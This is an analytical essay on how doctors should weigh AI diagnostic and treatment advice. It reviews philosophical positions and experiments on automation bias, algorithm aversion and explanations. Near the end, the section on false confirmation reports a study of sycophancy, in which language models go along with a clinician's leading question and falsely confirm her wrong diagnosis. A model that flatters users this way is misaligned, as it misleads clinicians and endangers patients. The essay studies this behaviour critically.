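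Suppose a clot detector flags 90% of scans that contain a clot and 10% of scans that don't, and it flags this patient's scan. If Dr Parker treats the flag as ordinary evidence, her conclusion depends on what she thought beforehand. Say the patient's symptoms and history had led her to put the chance of a clot at 10%. Out of 100 such patients, the detector flags 9 of the 10 who have a clot and 9 of the 90 who don't, so the chance rises to 50%. If she had started at 50%, it would have risen to 90%. If she instead treats the detector as an authority, she believes there is a clot because it flagged one, regardless of the patient's symptoms and history.

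Grote and Berens (2020) make a cautious case for deference. They imagine a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses of a skin lesion with similar confidence. Since the algorithm has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians, they suggest, deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice". Their reasoning seems to be that disagreeing with the algorithm is like disagreeing with a panel of specialists, which one doctor should hesitate to do. But a real panel could discuss this patient, and an algorithm that learned from specialists will also have learned any mistake they share. Grote and Berens add that the dermatologist can hardly tell how much weight to give the output without knowing how the algorithm arrived at it.

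Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2025), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, argue that AI has no epistemic authority in medicine. They start from Dylan Popowicz's view that a doctor has authority because she knows how to take part in a practice that tends to reach good answers, not because she has special acquaintance with the truth. In their account, Western medicine tests hypotheses and looks for causes, whereas machine learning looks for correlations in large amounts of data and cannot check its outputs against anything outside that data. They conclude that AI is outside the practice that gives doctors their authority, and that doctors should treat it as another useful tool.

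Kerasidou and Kerasidou consider an objection from the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that being able to produce good results matters more than being able to explain them. Doctors, for example, prescribe lithium to stabilise mood without knowing how it works. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine tries to close such gaps in understanding, partly through randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them.

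This reply confuses showing that a treatment works with explaining how it works. A randomised trial can show that lithium steadies people's mood without revealing the mechanism, and researchers can test AI advice in the same way, as the PETRUSHKA team did with its antidepressant tool. The argument still gives good reason to distrust treatment recommendations that nobody has tested in a trial. If a system has learned from hospital records that patients on a full dose lived longer, the reason may be that doctors withheld the drug from the frailest patients, and then the correlation is a poor guide to what the drug would do for Dr Parker's patient. This concern is a weaker reason to distrust software that finds clots on scans, because whether a clot is there doesn't depend on what a treatment would do.

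Hirmiz gives a different reason for denying that AI is the doctor's superior: it lacks understanding. A clinician who knows that a patient is a trans woman taking oestrogen can see why her oestrogen level is high and why nobody should lower it. A system trained on too few such patients may classify the high level as a sign of illness and recommend treatment to reduce it. Hirmiz accepts that more data might fix this case but expects the same problem with rare and new cases.

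AI systems may still have authority on narrow questions. Pozzi and colleagues accept that a few systems, such as those that detect diabetic eye disease from images, can give a final answer without other evidence. Kerasidou and Kerasidou mention that NICE, which assesses treatments for England's health service, has approved a skin cancer detector that can also work autonomously. When everything relevant is in the image, a doctor may make fewer mistakes by setting her own impression aside.

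Treatment is different, and Popowicz's account has implications here beyond those Kerasidou and Kerasidou draw from it. He holds that the right treatment for a patient depends partly on her values, so even a doctor has no authority that can replace her own reasons for choosing it. The doctor's job is to help her see what would be a good reason. If doctors lack that authority, consulting an AI doesn't give it to them.

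### Explanation or validation

A doctor who merely weighs AI advice still has to decide how much to rely on it, which is hard when the system is opaque. Holm (2023) describes two positions in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the Explanation View, a clinician is justified in using opaque output only if she has an explanation that lets her understand why the system produced it. On the Validation View, she is justified if the system has met the safety and reliability standards that apply to drugs and devices.

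Opacity is hard for developers to remove. Mishra explains that deep-learning models, which pass data through many layers of calculation, get much of their accuracy from tracking far more variables than a person could follow. Developers can build simpler models that people can understand. These may be less accurate, though some researchers dispute that. Developers can also keep the complex model and add a second program that approximates its behaviour.

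Many explanations of this second kind are heat maps, which colour the parts of a scan that most influenced the output. Holm describes two complaints about them. The doctor still has to guess which feature of the highlighted area mattered, and she will tend to assume it was whatever caught her own eye. The explanation may also fit the output without describing how the model reached it. Holm answers that a written caption would reduce the guesswork, and that many simplified scientific models, such as the ideal gas law, do explain things. But scientists have validated the gas law, and Holm concedes that explanation methods still need such validation. The reasons chatbots give on request call for the same caution. *Beyond Automation* warns that generative AI can produce plausible but fabricated clinical information, and a fabricated reason may be even harder to spot than a fabricated fact.

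Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a black-box algorithm can justify a clinician's belief if it is reliable, and that she can judge its reliability by indicators outside the algorithm. Similarly, a driver can trust her fuel gauge without knowing how it works, as long as it has been right before. If a detector has performed well on many scans like this one, Dr Parker can justifiably believe that there is a clot where it has marked one, even though she doesn't know which pattern triggered the mark.

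Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this compelling but argue that a justified belief does not always justify acting on it. An algorithm's diagnosis might justify a clinician's belief that a patient has cancer without justifying chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma had already said that their claim would not settle the ethics, so this is more a warning about how to use their argument than a refutation of it.

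Holm shows where the gap lies. Reasoning about what to do needs premises about what matters to the patient as well as premises about the facts. For the patient with the small clot, it might run as follows:

1. She has a small clot in her lung.
2. A full dose of anticoagulant would lower her risk of another clot by a certain amount and raise her risk of a bleed by another.
3. For her, the protection is worth the extra risk of bleeding.
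4. So she should take the full dose.

A validated detector can support the first premise, and trials can support the second, but even a highly accurate system's accuracy does not help establish the third. Because PE-TER outputs only the conclusion, it is easy to overlook that somebody had to settle the third premise to reach it.

Holm concludes that validation may be enough for some decisions, but that shared decision-making also requires explanation, because a patient who doesn't know the rationale for a treatment is poorly equipped to consent to it. In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system recommends a double mastectomy for a woman with cancer, and her clinician can't tell her why the system ranks this above the alternatives.

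But the woman could be asking why the system ranked the operation first, or why the operation would be better for her. She most needs an answer to the second question, and her doctor can give one without being able to answer the first if there is good published evidence for the operation. The doctor can't answer the second question only when the recommendation departs from the published evidence, as it might if the system has found a pattern nobody knew about. The system's good track record would then be a reason to investigate the recommendation, but it would give the woman very little to weigh against the loss of both breasts.

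### When the doctor and the system disagree

The simplest rule for disagreements is to defer to the system. This is quick, and if the system makes fewer errors, it will spare some patients harm. Pozzi and colleagues object that the rule's defenders are too hasty in treating a system as an expert on the basis of its performance. They argue that claims that AI outperforms doctors are often inflated, and that the doctor has evidence the system lacks. PE-TER can compare the patient's data with data from similar patients, but Dr Parker can see how ill the patient looks and hear about her bad experiences with anticoagulants.

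The complaint about inflated claims may not hold for long, because the systems keep improving. The complaint about missing evidence should last longer, though it too will weaken as hospitals feed more of the patient's record into their software. But Pozzi and colleagues point out that the more kinds of data a system takes in, the harder it is for the doctor to tell how much each kind counted.

Official documents put more emphasis on overruling. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output, and the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association have issued similar guidance. Pozzi and colleagues object that such documents don't say when overruling is right, so a doctor might reject good advice because she dislikes machines. That is fair, but they acknowledge that allowing doctors to overrule AI doesn't mean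 telling them to, and hardly anyone defends overruling as a general policy. Their example of the harm it can do is from outside medicine. In 2015, somebody overrode a computerised safety system on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, an English theme park, and five people were seriously injured. They think that cases in which doctors harm patients by overruling correct AI advice are largely under-researched.

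Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor may go ahead if the AI system confirms her diagnosis, but must get a second physician's opinion if it contradicts her. They argue that when the system contradicts her, she must justify whichever answer she chooses, and that she can't work out a justification with an opaque system as she could with a colleague. The second physician can question her, and afterwards either of them can explain the decision to the patient.

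A second physician's review takes time, which a patient in the emergency department may not have, and *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* adds that it is expensive and may introduce more subjectivity. The second doctor may also suggest another treatment. A more serious objection, from Hirmiz, is that the rule makes the system useless where it could help most, when it has picked up something that no human would. In the three-centre test of a clot detector, the software missed fewer clots than the radiologists did. If a clot is faint enough for one radiologist to miss, a second may well miss it too, and the two would then outvote the software even though it was right.

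A doctor might instead settle on a view between her own and the algorithm's. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a way to combine the doctor's probabilities for each diagnosis with the algorithm's. Mishra discusses the philosophical version of this, the "equal weight view" of disagreement between equals. On this view, if one clinician puts the chance of a disease at 30% and an equally good one puts it at 70%, both should move to 50%. To apply such views to AI, Mishra suggests that the doctor first form an opinion using only the data the system has, then consider how reliable the system is compared with her, revise her opinion, and only then add whatever else she knows about the patient. This order keeps her from mistaking a difference in information for a difference in skill.

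Averaging works for probabilities but not for treatments. Pozzi and colleagues imagine Dr Parker responding to PE-TER by choosing a short course of anticoagulant, and they present this as a better-informed decision than her original plan. It would be better informed if the disagreement had made her notice that she was underestimating the danger of the clot. But a short course might also expose the patient to some of the bleeding risk without enough of the protection, and falling between the two recommendations is not a reason to choose it.

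Hirmiz proposes treating the system as an "epistemic nudge", a source that is better than the doctor in some important ways and worse in others, so the doctor should pay attention to it without yielding to it. (The term is unrelated to Sunstein's nudges, which steer people's choices.) Hirmiz compares the system to a chess engine that marks an exchange of queens as a blunder. The exchange may be an excellent move against a friend whose whole strategy depends on the queen, but only someone who knows the friend can tell.

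What a nudge requires depends on the stakes. In a high-risk case, the doctor might consult several colleagues, look for an explanation of the output and report the disagreement to researchers. She might try the AI's suggestion if it could do only slight and reversible harm, her own plan was unlikely to work and she had nothing better to offer. Good doctors already do something close to this with an odd lab result, and of all the rules it seems the most sensible. It is also vague. Telling a doctor with eight patients waiting to take the system seriously doesn't help her much in deciding when she has thought about it enough.

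### Disagreements over evidence, weight and values

Pozzi and colleagues would ask what the disagreement is about, because they think the search for a rule goes wrong when it asks who the authority is. Dr Parker and PE-TER may have different evidence, because she has met the patient and it has only the scan and perhaps the record. They may have the same evidence but give it different weight, for instance by measuring the danger of the patient's earlier bleeding against different baselines. Or their recommendations may reflect different values, such as how bad a clot is considered compared with a bleed.

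When a doctor and an AI system disagree because they have different evidence, the remedy is usually to gather more. Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and would send the patient home, while the AI system flags a probable cardiac event and recommends admission and further tests. The tests may well settle the question, and an unnecessary night in hospital usually does much less harm than a missed heart attack. So the doctor has good reason to order them even if she thinks the software is probably wrong.

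Differences in weighting are harder to find, because an opaque system doesn't show how much the kidney disease affected its recommendation. If the software allows it, Dr Parker could run the case again without that entry and see whether the recommendation changes.

Patients should settle disagreements about values, such as whether a bleed is worse than a clot. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably judge between rival authorities whose knowledge they aren't equipped to assess. The warning is right about disagreements over how to read a scan, but it would be a poor reason to leave patients out of disagreements about values.

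This way of sorting disagreements is more useful than a single rule, but it assumes that the doctor can tell what she and the system disagree about, and often she can't. PE-TER might recommend a full dose because it estimates a low risk of bleeding, or because its developers chose a target that gives bleeding little weight, and the recommendation looks the same either way. Pozzi and colleagues also argue that doctors need not always resolve a disagreement, because it can make them more careful. Someone still has to decide tonight whether the patient gets the drug, but the doctor can leave open the question of who was right, which gives her a reason to watch the patient more closely afterwards.

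### When they agree

Kempt and Nagel's rule lets the doctor be less cautious when the system agrees with her. Pozzi and colleagues disagree because both may be wrong. They borrow the term "false confirmation" from Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025) for cases in which a mistaken doctor becomes more confident because an AI system has made the same mistake. Jongsma and Sand (2022) had already argued that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does, because nobody can tell real agreement from coincidence without knowing the reasons behind each judgement.

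Hirmiz disagrees, giving the example of a couple choosing a wedding cake. If both prefer the red velvet, they should order it, even if one likes the sweetness and the other the texture. The comparison is imperfect because the couple's liking the cake makes it the right choice, whereas a doctor and a detector can agree that an artery contains a clot and both be wrong. Hirmiz is still right that agreement without reasons is evidence, but its strength depends on whether the doctor and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

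Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each wrong in 10 out of every 100 yes-or-no cases. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in 1 case and both right in 81, so when they agree they are wrong 1 time in 82. If the system shares half of the doctor's errors, they are both wrong in 5 cases and both right in 85, so when they agree they are wrong 1 time in 18. If they are always wrong on the same cases, they are wrong 1 time in 10 when they agree, and the doctor learns nothing from the agreement.

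If the system learned from doctors with the same training and habits as the doctor using it, its errors are likely to overlap with hers. Grote and Berens suggest that learning from expert clinicians is a reason to defer to the algorithm, but it is also a reason to give less weight to the algorithm's agreement with one. The overlap will be greater still if the doctor looks at the output before making up her own mind. Hirmiz would count the system's agreement as a second opinion, which is reasonable only if the doctor has already committed to a view.

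### Which differences matter

Several common complaints about AI advice also apply to human advice. Doctors' reasoning can be opaque even to themselves. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* observes that experienced clinicians recognise patterns before they invoke mechanisms, and a colleague who thinks a patient "looks septic" may be unable to explain why in much more detail. Human advisers also miss context, repeat one another's errors and present value judgements as medical facts. A guideline that recommends anticoagulants for everyone above a certain level of risk relies on some view of how bad a clot is compared with a bleed. A doctor who applies it without asking the patient makes the same mistake as one who follows PE-TER without asking her. If opacity and hidden value judgements make it wrong to defer to software, they make it equally wrong to defer to a guideline or a senior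 consultant.

AI advice differs from a consultant's in two ways that matter morally. The doctor often can't give the software new information and have it revise its advice, and the software has no duties to the patient. A consultant who hears that the patient is terrified of another bleed can take this into account and owes it to her to do so, but PE-TER may have no field for it. A lab test has the same two limitations, but it doesn't recommend a treatment, so nobody expects its result to reflect what the patient wants.

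These differences give the doctor more to do. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* calls her a fiduciary, someone who must act in the patient's interests, and holds that she remains responsible for making sure decisions reflect those interests and not just a statistical forecast. When two doctors discuss a case, either may notice that nobody has asked the patient what she thinks about the risk of bleeding, but a doctor who consults only the software has to notice this herself.

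## How clinicians respond to AI advice in experiments and practice

Researchers usually test how clinicians respond to AI advice by giving them cases with known answers, attaching advice that is sometimes wrong, and recording their decisions. In these experiments, clinicians often follow bad advice and also reject much good advice. Nearly all the experiments concern diagnosis, so they are better evidence about whether clinicians check that advice is reliable than about whether they ask what the patient values.

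### Two error rates

A clinician's mistakes in responding to AI advice have two separate rates: the share of wrong advice that she follows and the share of right advice that she rejects. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, raises the first rate. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, raises the second.

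The table shows four imaginary doctors who each receive the same 100 pieces of advice on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan shows a clot. The advice is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

| Clinician | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Total overrides | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Ellis | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Dr Ford | 16 of 80 (20%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 | 32 |
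| Dr Gray | 18 of 80 (22.5%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 | 36 |
| Dr Hall | 0 of 80 | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 | 20 |

A hospital can easily count how often its doctors override the software, but it can learn very little from the count. Dr Ellis, Dr Ford and Dr Gray override it equally often, yet Dr Ellis makes no mistakes and Dr Gray makes 36. Dr Ford would do as well by overriding 20 pieces of advice at random. Dr Hall follows all the advice and makes fewer mistakes than Dr Ford or Dr Gray. So a clinician who accepts advice uncritically can be right more often than one who thinks for herself but overrides badly.

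If *a* is the share of advice that is right, *r* the share of right advice that the clinician rejects, and *f* the share of wrong advice that she follows, then:

override rate = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*)

When *a* is 0.8 and the override rate is 20%, this reduces to *f* = 4*r*. The clinician could be rejecting between none and a quarter of the right advice, and following between none and all of the wrong advice. Finding the two rates requires establishing which advice was right, and in a hospital that may take months of follow-up.

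A clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice may have made the same mistake without it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023) reports a pilot study in which radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. When the software wrongly called eight healthy cases abnormal, the radiologists did too 86.0% of the time. But they had already called the same cases abnormal 51.4% of the time without the software. The wrong advice therefore explains about 35 of the 86 percentage points, and this estimate is rough because it rests on only eight cases.

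### Following wrong advice

In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine each read eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

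About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the others resisted it every time. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Radiologists showed algorithm aversion when rating the advice, which they considered poorer if they thought it came from an AI system, but they relied on it just as much. The result suggests that some apparent automation bias is a readiness to go along with any advice received before making up one's own mind.

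Later experiments mostly lack a comparison with human advice, but some found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

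Advice from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can mislead physicians in the same way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

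Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This average probably understates the harm done by a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed-advice group were sound and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

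The trial was small, and a good system would not be wrong half the time on cases like these. But the physicians had no reason to expect so many errors, and a clinician who uses a real system on an unusual group of patients may not expect them either. It is also discouraging that the training did not protect the physicians, because hospitals are likely to rely on training as a safeguard.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a similar trial of a different safeguard. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three cases for both groups. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, based on the average of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher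 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This could spare patients some errors, but it doesn't show that the physicians got better at scrutinizing advice themselves. A physician who distrusts ChatGPT because the light is red may just be deferring to the three models behind the light. The single score also combines the two error rates, so a warning could raise the score even if it made physicians reject more sound advice, as long as they also rejected enough bad advice.

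### Learning from outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting bad AI advice once they see how their patients fare. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, participants treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were in fact meaningless, because the drug was equally effective or ineffective in both groups of patients.

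In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others, so they withheld it from many who would have benefited. They also rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the supposedly sensitive patients and 47.2 for the others, though the correct rating for both groups was zero.

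This happened partly because following the advice affected what the physicians saw. In the second experiment, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 supposedly sensitive patients and saw about 16 of them recover. She left 6 or 7 untreated, and 4 or 5 of those recovered. The recovery rate was the same in both groups, but 16 recoveries after treatment make more of an impression than 4 or 5 without it. A clinician who nearly always follows a system's advice has the same difficulty in practice, because she seldom sees what would have happened otherwise.

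However, this can't be the whole explanation. Physicians left about 19 of the 30 supposedly insensitive patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, so they should have realized that the drug was unnecessary. They still rated the drug at nearly 50 for that group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deference can be reasonable in the physicians' position. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had probably assumed that somebody had validated the system, and work in a profession that trains them to follow established classifications. This defence is persuasive for the first few patients, but much less so by the sixtieth. It also doesn't explain the effectiveness ratings, since the physicians could have based these on the recoveries they saw, whatever they thought of the labels.

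In the first experiment, neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability had a significant effect on how they prescribed. A hospital that asked its clinicians how much they trust the software might therefore not find the ones who defer to it most.

### Rejecting right advice

Other clinicians give good advice too little weight. Digital Health Insights' *Does AI matter if human clinicians ignore it?* (2023) describes an MIT and Harvard Medical School experiment with 180 radiologists in the United States and Vietnam. The radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from a program that had outperformed about two in three radiologists in earlier tests. Although the researchers told them the program was highly accurate, its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists sometimes discounted predictions that conflicted with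 their own conclusions.

The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Confident predictions improved diagnoses, while uncertain ones made them worse. The predictions also helped when the radiologists were unsure, and did harm when they had been certain. The researchers concluded that, for most cases, either the radiologist or the program should decide alone.

*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy in medical decision making* (2024) gives a more direct figure for rejection, based on researchers' reanalysis of their own data on physicians who used a diagnostic system. In 359 cases, the system was right and the physician's own view was wrong. Physicians who saw only the system's answer still made the wrong diagnosis in 170 of these cases (47%). When the system also explained its answer, they were wrong in 160 (45%).

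A rejection rate near one half is high, but it doesn't prove algorithm aversion, because physicians might reject a colleague's corrections just as often. Distinguishing algorithm aversion from a general reluctance to accept correction requires an experiment that varies the source of the advice, as Gaube's team did.

Language models working alone have sometimes outperformed physicians who had access to them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, though Goh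 and colleagues give a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

Some of the physicians probably rejected good advice. Others may never have received it, because they had to consult the model themselves and could have asked it poor questions or not asked about the part of the case they got wrong.

Clinicians sometimes make good use of AI advice. In the three-centre test of a clot detector, radiologists and software together made far fewer errors than either did alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. The benefit shrank markedly when the model's output was biased.

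AI advice can also help when clinicians have little time to consider it. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 clinicians to decide, within a time limit, whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians made more correct decisions when a display summarised the patient's information and recommended an intervention than when they had no AI support, even though some recommendations were wrong. A display that only summarised the information brought no significant improvement, but the two displays did not differ significantly either, so the recommendation may not explain the improvement. Participants disagreed sharply about the recommendations. Some liked having a check on their own decision, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them.

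The two error rates count each piece of advice as either followed or rejected whole, which suits a yes-or-no diagnosis better than a treatment plan. In a 2023 experiment, 24 intensive care clinicians received recommendations from an AI system while making decisions about real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the system and some trusted it, but clinicians often chose which parts of a recommendation to follow, reject or put off, which the researchers called "negotiation". For example, a doctor might give the recommended fluids now and wait an hour before deciding on a drug to raise blood pressure.

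A decision to accept only part of an AI recommendation could count as an override or as acceptance in a hospital's records, depending on the definition. It is also harder to score than a diagnosis. This kind of negotiation can be the most careful response, because the clinician has to ask what each part of the recommendation is for, but it can also be a compromise by a clinician who has not tried to understand the system.

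### Whether explanations help

Philosophers disagree about whether clinicians need to know why an opaque system gave its advice, but experiments can test how explanations affect their decisions. The largest recent experiments are in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*. They compared three kinds of explanation (a heat map of the photograph, a set of similar images, and a written explanation from a language model) with a prediction accompanied only by a confidence score.

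In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether skin lesions were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 lesions that each person saw. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they saw the AI's advice.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
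| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations made people follow the software more whether it was right or wrong, so they do not seem to help people tell good advice from bad. Compared with a bare prediction, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the software was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations improve overall accuracy if the software is right more than about 58% of the time.

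The other experiment gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The software's help raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, and its wrong predictions barely reduced accuracy. Predictions with written explanations raised accuracy less than predictions alone (17.7 points compared with 25.8), though the difference could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians relied on their own expertise and resisted the software's errors.

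That conclusion is too generous, because physicians who are right about one time in nine have little accuracy to lose. A wrong prediction could have replaced one wrong answer with another without affecting the score. The same problem affects how the researchers identified "deferential" participants, defined as those who were wrong in every case where the software was wrong. A physician who ignored the software completely and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss both of two such cases about 78% of the time, and so would count as deferential.

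The study also contains evidence that physicians rejected the software's advice. On the four main diseases, the software was right in about four cases out of five, but physicians who had seen its predictions put the right diagnosis first in only about a third of cases. So when the software was right, they put its answer first at most about 41% of the time. Their top three diagnoses included the right one about 60% of the time. Some physicians evidently treated the prediction as one possibility, which is reasonable when they have only a photograph. But they failed to put correct advice first so often that the results don't show they could tell good advice from bad.

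Better evidence that expertise helps comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were deferential, though students with less knowledge would also miss more cases on their own. One clear benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely. When physicians saw the software's advice before forming their own view, more of them were deferential, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, when the advice came with written explanations. But the order did not significantly affect their final accuracy.

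Spitzer and colleagues (2026) found more benefit from explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment that gave radiologists a language model's diagnosis in different formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a comparison of possible diagnoses. LMU Klinikum (2026), a hospital in Munich, reports that radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often when the model presented a comparison. A list of alternatives can seem to cover every possibility.

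The two studies are compatible, because a radiologist can check each step of an argument about a scan against what she sees and knows, whereas a layperson who reads that a mole has an irregular border has little to check it against. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends partly on the reader's ability to recognise a mistake in it. Clinicians often use AI where their own knowledge is limited, so even an experienced doctor may sometimes be no better able than a layperson to check an explanation.

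### Agreeing on a wrong answer

A clinician and an AI system can also agree on a wrong answer, which Rosenbacke and colleagues warn about as "false confirmation". *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), a study of oncologists who used AI for lung cancer, distinguishes false confirmation from three other errors. "True" and "false" describe whether the AI's answer is correct, and "confirmation" and "conflict" describe whether it matches what the clinician already thought.

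| Error | Clinician's first view | AI advice | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True conflict error | Wrong | Right | Rejects the advice |
| False conflict error | Right | Wrong | Gives up her view |
| False confirmation error | Wrong | Wrong | Keeps a wrong view |
| True confirmation error | Right | Right | Changes to a wrong view |

False conflict errors especially reduce the accuracy of good clinicians, who have more right answers to give up. In the data behind the 2024 reply to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the best performers made 26 wrong diagnoses without AI and 38 with it. The same system could therefore make a hospital's best clinicians less accurate, even if the hospital introduced it to help the weakest.

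False confirmation, in which the AI agrees with a clinician's wrong answer, is harder to detect because her accuracy score doesn't change. It does harm by changing what she does next. For example, a doctor who wrongly suspects a muscle strain might plan to order a scan because she isn't sure, then decide against it when the software agrees with her. So researchers who want to find false confirmation have to measure confidence or further testing as well as accuracy.

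Few experiments measure clinicians' confidence, but *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), a pilot study of general practitioners diagnosing skin lesions, did. When fictitious AI advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points while the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. Some of these doctors had changed their diagnoses, so the figures don't isolate cases where wrong advice confirmed a doctor's existing mistake. They do show that a rise in a doctor's confidence is poor evidence that the advice was correct.

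Chatbots can also falsely confirm a clinician's mistake when her question reveals what she believes. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (2026) examines how misleading context affects language models' diagnoses, including their tendency to agree with the user. A clinician who asks, "This looks like a cyst, doesn't it?" may steer the model towards a cyst and then take its confident reply as independent support. The paper suggests describing the case neutrally and recording the clinician's and the model's opinions before either is shared, but says these safeguards still need testing.

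### From the laboratory to the clinic

Clinicians may behave differently when treating real patients. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) notes that its participants worked online, knowing that their diagnosis would not affect anyone's treatment. In practice, fear of harming someone or being sued might make them more careful, while tiredness and interruptions might make them less so. Clinicians in practice would also have a patient to examine, whereas Xu's physicians had only photographs and those in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues had only a label and an outcome.

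Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. It was wrong in half of the cases in the Pakistani group with planted errors and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms in Dratsch's experiment. Such high rates make it easier to measure how people respond to errors, but they are little help in estimating how many patients a real system would harm. Deference to a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases would harm far fewer patients, though clinicians might become worse at noticing its errors.

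Few studies take place in real clinics, and those that do seldom measure either error rate. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with real consultations. The researchers could not distinguish the notes doctors wrote with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and they take this as compelling evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. The result does count against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if it had mostly suggested what they would have written anyway. A few serious cases of deference could also go unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

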